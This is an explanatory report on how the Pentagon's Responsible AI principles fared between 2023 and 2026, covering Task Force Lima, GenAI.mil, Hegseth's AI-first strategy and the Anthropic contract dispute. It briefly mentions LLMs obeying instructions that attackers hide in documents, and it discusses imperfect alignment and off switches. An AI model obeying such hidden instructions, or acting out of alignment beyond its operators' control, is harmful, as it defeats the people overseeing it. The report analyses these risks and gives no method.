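In December of the same year, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found, as FEDweek reported, that the department had identified some AI jobs, such as computer scientist, but had not made anyone responsible for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. Until it knows who its AI specialists are, the department will find it hard to work out how many more it needs or whom to train in Responsible AI.

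The department only partially agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a timeline for this work. In August 2024 it said it would label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but that it needed more money to finish. A year later it had given GAO no further information. GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration between components were still open in May 2026, and in October GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out. GAO cannot enforce its recommendations, so unless Congress acts, the department can agree with them and still not carry them out.

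### Cuts to independent testing

The "reliable" principle also depends on an office that the CDAO does not control. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons in realistic combat conditions and reports the results to Congress. The office had a seat on the Working Council from the start.

In a 28 May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. The services run most of the tests, so the order did not end military AI testing. But a service that has spent years developing a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass, and the office exists partly to check for that bias. AI also makes the office's job harder, because somebody has to develop new tests for systems that keep learning after deployment.

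## How did the Pentagon take up generative AI, and how did "Responsible AI" change its meaning?

The department studied generative AI for 16 months, began a few pilot projects, and in December 2025 made the technology available to its whole workforce of about three million people. A month later, Secretary Hegseth extended the term "Responsible AI", which had covered the department's own duties, such as testing its systems properly. He also used it to mean that suppliers must provide AI models with no ideological slant and no limits on lawful military use. He did not withdraw the five ethical principles, which formally remain in force.

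### Task Force Lima

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. The services and military commands were already looking for ways to use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, in intelligence, planning and office work. Without coordination, they could easily have paid for the same tools several times. According to the CDAO's announcement, Hicks also wanted the department to be able to protect itself against generative AI.

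The team was to develop generative AI tools, evaluate them, recommend how to use them and monitor the department's use of them. Hicks added five objectives, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. The team was to speed up promising projects, connect scattered ones, work out what generative AI would change in areas such as training and policy, teach people to use it responsibly, and coordinate with outsiders, including other agencies and companies. None of this gave the team power over a military service's projects or money, so, like the JAIC, it could do little more than help and advise.

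Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led the task force. Its members came from the services, the Joint Staff, the Secretary's staff, other defence agencies and the intelligence agencies, and experts from companies and universities advised them. The team opened an online portal where staff from the department and the rest of the federal government could propose uses for generative AI. This was a quick way to measure demand, but the proposals were a weaker guide to where the technology would work, because people who volunteer ideas for a new tool are often enthusiasts.

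The department expected the task force to last 12 to 18 months, and became less open about it towards the end. From August 2024, spokespeople did not arrange interviews with Lugo or directly answer questions about the final report, according to DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024). In October, a spokesperson said the CDAO was reviewing the findings to make sure its plans fitted President Biden's new national security memorandum on AI. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, closed the task force on 11 December.

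Plumb said the team had submitted a detailed report, but she released only the executive summary, according to the trade association AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. The three-page summary has no test results and no count or ranking of the proposals, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

### What the task force found

The task force saw many possible uses for generative AI in military operations and administration, but thought units would have to find the best ones by experimenting. It also weighed four technical problems. LLMs hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, and could invent an enemy unit in an intelligence summary. Nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes the "traceable" principle hard to follow. Models also have security weaknesses, such as following instructions that an attacker has hidden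 in a document. Methods for testing them were limited, partly because users can ask a chatbot anything and testers can try only a small share of the possible questions.

The team wrote that the technology would "never be perfect" and that leaders should use it only where it was well suited. It said people needed to understand the technology's limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security.

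The task force was also concerned about leaks, since an employee who pastes a sensitive document into a public chatbot sends it outside the department. It wanted to give staff secure alternatives more quickly, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two experimental chatbots run by the department. A subtler problem is "classification by aggregation", where facts that are harmless separately become secret when combined. An LLM with access to fuel orders, leave calendars and flight bookings might reveal a deployment that none of those records mentions. The task force recommended more research on this because it is largely a government problem that commercial developers have little reason to solve.

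Other obstacles were internal. The department needed more people who understood generative AI, as well as more compute, the processing power that AI models run on. Even the most advanced pilots were short of compute. The department's purchasing rules suited hardware better than software that needs constant testing and updates, and its process for approving software for military networks was too slow to keep up with new security risks.

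The task force's main advice was to keep running pilots, put test teams inside them and expand the ones that did well. It wanted the department to buy commercial models where it could, and to save its own research money for military tasks that those models handled badly. It also asked for:

- plain-language guidance for users on what the tools can and can't do
- provisional approval for LLM services from the main cloud providers
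- network approvals that every component would accept, so that the Navy would not have to repeat the Army's checks
- a clear signal to industry of how much computing power the department would need, especially for classified work
- recognition for leaders who started responsible pilots

This was mostly sensible, but it depended on offices that soon lost many of their people. The task force's final plan named the CDAO as the lead for all eight of its continuing tasks. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation was supposed to help the CDAO find better ways to test generative AI.

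### From pilots to GenAI.mil

Plumb replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the CDAO that worked with the Defense Innovation Unit. She said the task force's recommendations were concrete enough for the department to move to "actual execution", according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. The cell would quickly try out promising tools, check whether troops used them and whether they could work on a larger scale, and pass the successful ones on for wider purchase.

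It started with $100 million from the fiscal 2024 and 2025 budgets. About $35 million was for four pilots, two in warfighting and two in administration, that would run in 90-day stages. Small and non-traditional companies were to get $40 million. Another $20 million was for compute and "sandboxes", separate environments where developers can experiment without endangering live systems.

The cell took its priorities from 15 areas of use that the task force had identified, which CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists:

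| Warfighting | Administration |
|---|---|
| Command and decision support | Financial systems |
| Operational planning | Human resources |
| Logistics | Logistics and supply chains |
| Weapons development and testing | Health care information |
| Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Legal analysis and compliance |
| Intelligence | Procurement |
| Information operations | Software development and cybersecurity |
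| Cyber operations | |

These areas cover so much of the department's work that they give little idea of what the task force thought most useful, or too dangerous to try.

The CDAO launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 on a much larger scale. It gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots, and all five of the department's services have made it their preferred AI platform. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. Task Force Lima had wanted pilots before any department-wide deployment, and the year between its closure and the launch of GenAI.mil was long enough for about four 90-day rounds of pilots.

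The Pentagon's use of generative AI has grown very quickly. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that the department had about 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. He said that 1.7 million people had now used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than two million users in a single week. Mazol's total was probably out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number in early July.

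These figures show that the platform is popular, but not whether its answers are accurate or save time. The shortage of compute has also continued. Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, said at the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job, which would reduce running costs.

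In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Mazol said that advanced models would spread to the secret and top secret networks and to even more restricted programmes. Mistakes could be much more serious there than in office work. In August the CDAO still listed its toolkit for applying the ethical principles only at the unclassified levels.

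### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. One paragraph redefined "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It contained five orders:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth tied this to a ban on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).
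- It must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses.
- The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, which would be a primary criterion in buying AI.
- The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

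Hegseth also wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Researchers use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or give evidence for the comparison. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and officials had to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law.

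The ban on ideological tuning overlaps with the "equitable" principle, since both concern distorted outputs. But the principle covers every kind of unintended bias, including a target classifier's failure in snow, while Hegseth was writing mainly about how models answer questions. The two could also conflict. If an Army team corrected promotion software that had learned to favour men, officials might disagree about whether the correction improved accuracy or was DEI.

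The "any lawful use" clause fits the wording of "responsible", which makes DoD personnel answerable for how they use AI and doesn't mention suppliers. The department's own rules still apply, so a commander could have a model with no supplier restrictions and still have to follow a department policy that is stricter than the law. But the clause removes an outside check, which is a real loss because GAO found that DoD components manage their AI projects unevenly.

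Hegseth wrote little about the records that the "traceable" principle requires. But in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expected the department's new data and auditing plans to increase demand for records of where data came from and how AI contributed to decisions, which would help with traceability.

"Reliable" is the hardest principle to reconcile with the strategy. Testers would have less than a month to check each new model, and would have to start again with the next release. Hegseth argues that models are getting "smarter and more robust every day" and that feedback from troops can reveal faults within days. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts emails, but much less so for software that helps choose targets, because the first fault might kill someone.

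Imperfect alignment is also the problem that the "governable" principle was written to address. Accepting more misalignment makes off switches more necessary, but Hegseth did not mention them. All five principles are department policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive them for a project they slow down.

### Do the principles still apply?

In January Hegseth left out the principles without rescinding or amending them. In October 2026 GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. It mentioned no withdrawal or new wording in its account of the guidance since 2019, and it said Hegseth's paragraph had "clarified" the term. Vincent pointed out that the later switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" did not change existing AI rules either.

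Their position has weakened, though. The order to bring existing guidance into line presumably covers the principles and the Pathway. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch planned to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy, and was checking AI projects against current policy to find gaps and risks.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) was much harsher. It objected that Hegseth had omitted any mention of ethical AI, and argued that uses of AI would now have to meet only the ordinary legal standard for force. It conceded that he had not explicitly dropped the policy on human control of weapons, which it called "meaningful human control", though the department's directive uses the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline fairly summarizes the strategy's priorities but overstates the change in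 formal policy.

The department answers that military AI is a race, so delay is the greater danger. Its top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" when asked about calls to slow AI development, according to Graham. Hicks also wanted speed, but she hoped to get it by earning the troops' trust, while Hegseth is trying to get it by removing checks. If hurried systems fail in the field, he may lose that trust and some of the time he saved.

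President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 restored some of the older language. It requires AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House, and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for them. These requirements are close to "reliable", "governable" and "responsible", and they include the idea of robustness, which the department's lawyers had removed in 2020. Trump also ordered Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons. That revision could matter more than the January paragraph, because the directive contains the rule on human judgment. The June memorandum also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum, which the CDAO had used as the framework for Task Force Lima's findings.

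### Contract terms and the dispute with Anthropic

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, issued guidance on buying "unbiased" AI. It carries out a 2025 executive order from Trump and closely matches Hegseth's ban on ideological tuning. LLMs must answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty and avoid favouring ideological views. The guidance gives buyers standard text for tenders and contracts, and a template for deciding what a supplier must disclose (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Components must follow the White House's rules but can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

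The guidance may help with traceability by addressing the Air Force's 2025 complaint that suppliers revealed too little about their models. But the disclosures cover truthfulness and neutrality, so a supplier could probably make them without showing how its model performs in combat.

The "any lawful use" clause caused far more trouble. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses. The company refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department's Chief Information Officer then ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit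 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic called this retaliation for refusing to support mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). The department maintained that having Claude in its systems was itself a security risk. Its wider policy reflects a reasonable worry that a supplier that can rule out certain operations has some control over what the military does. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without approval, disable or modify a system troops depend on. But the department could have bought from a competitor, and labelling a supplier a security risk goes much further than switching suppliers.

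Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that Hegseth had acted under two different laws. The two resulting cases have gone in opposite directions. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked one designation in March. In August the judge ruled that it was retaliation for public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

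On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported. The September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.
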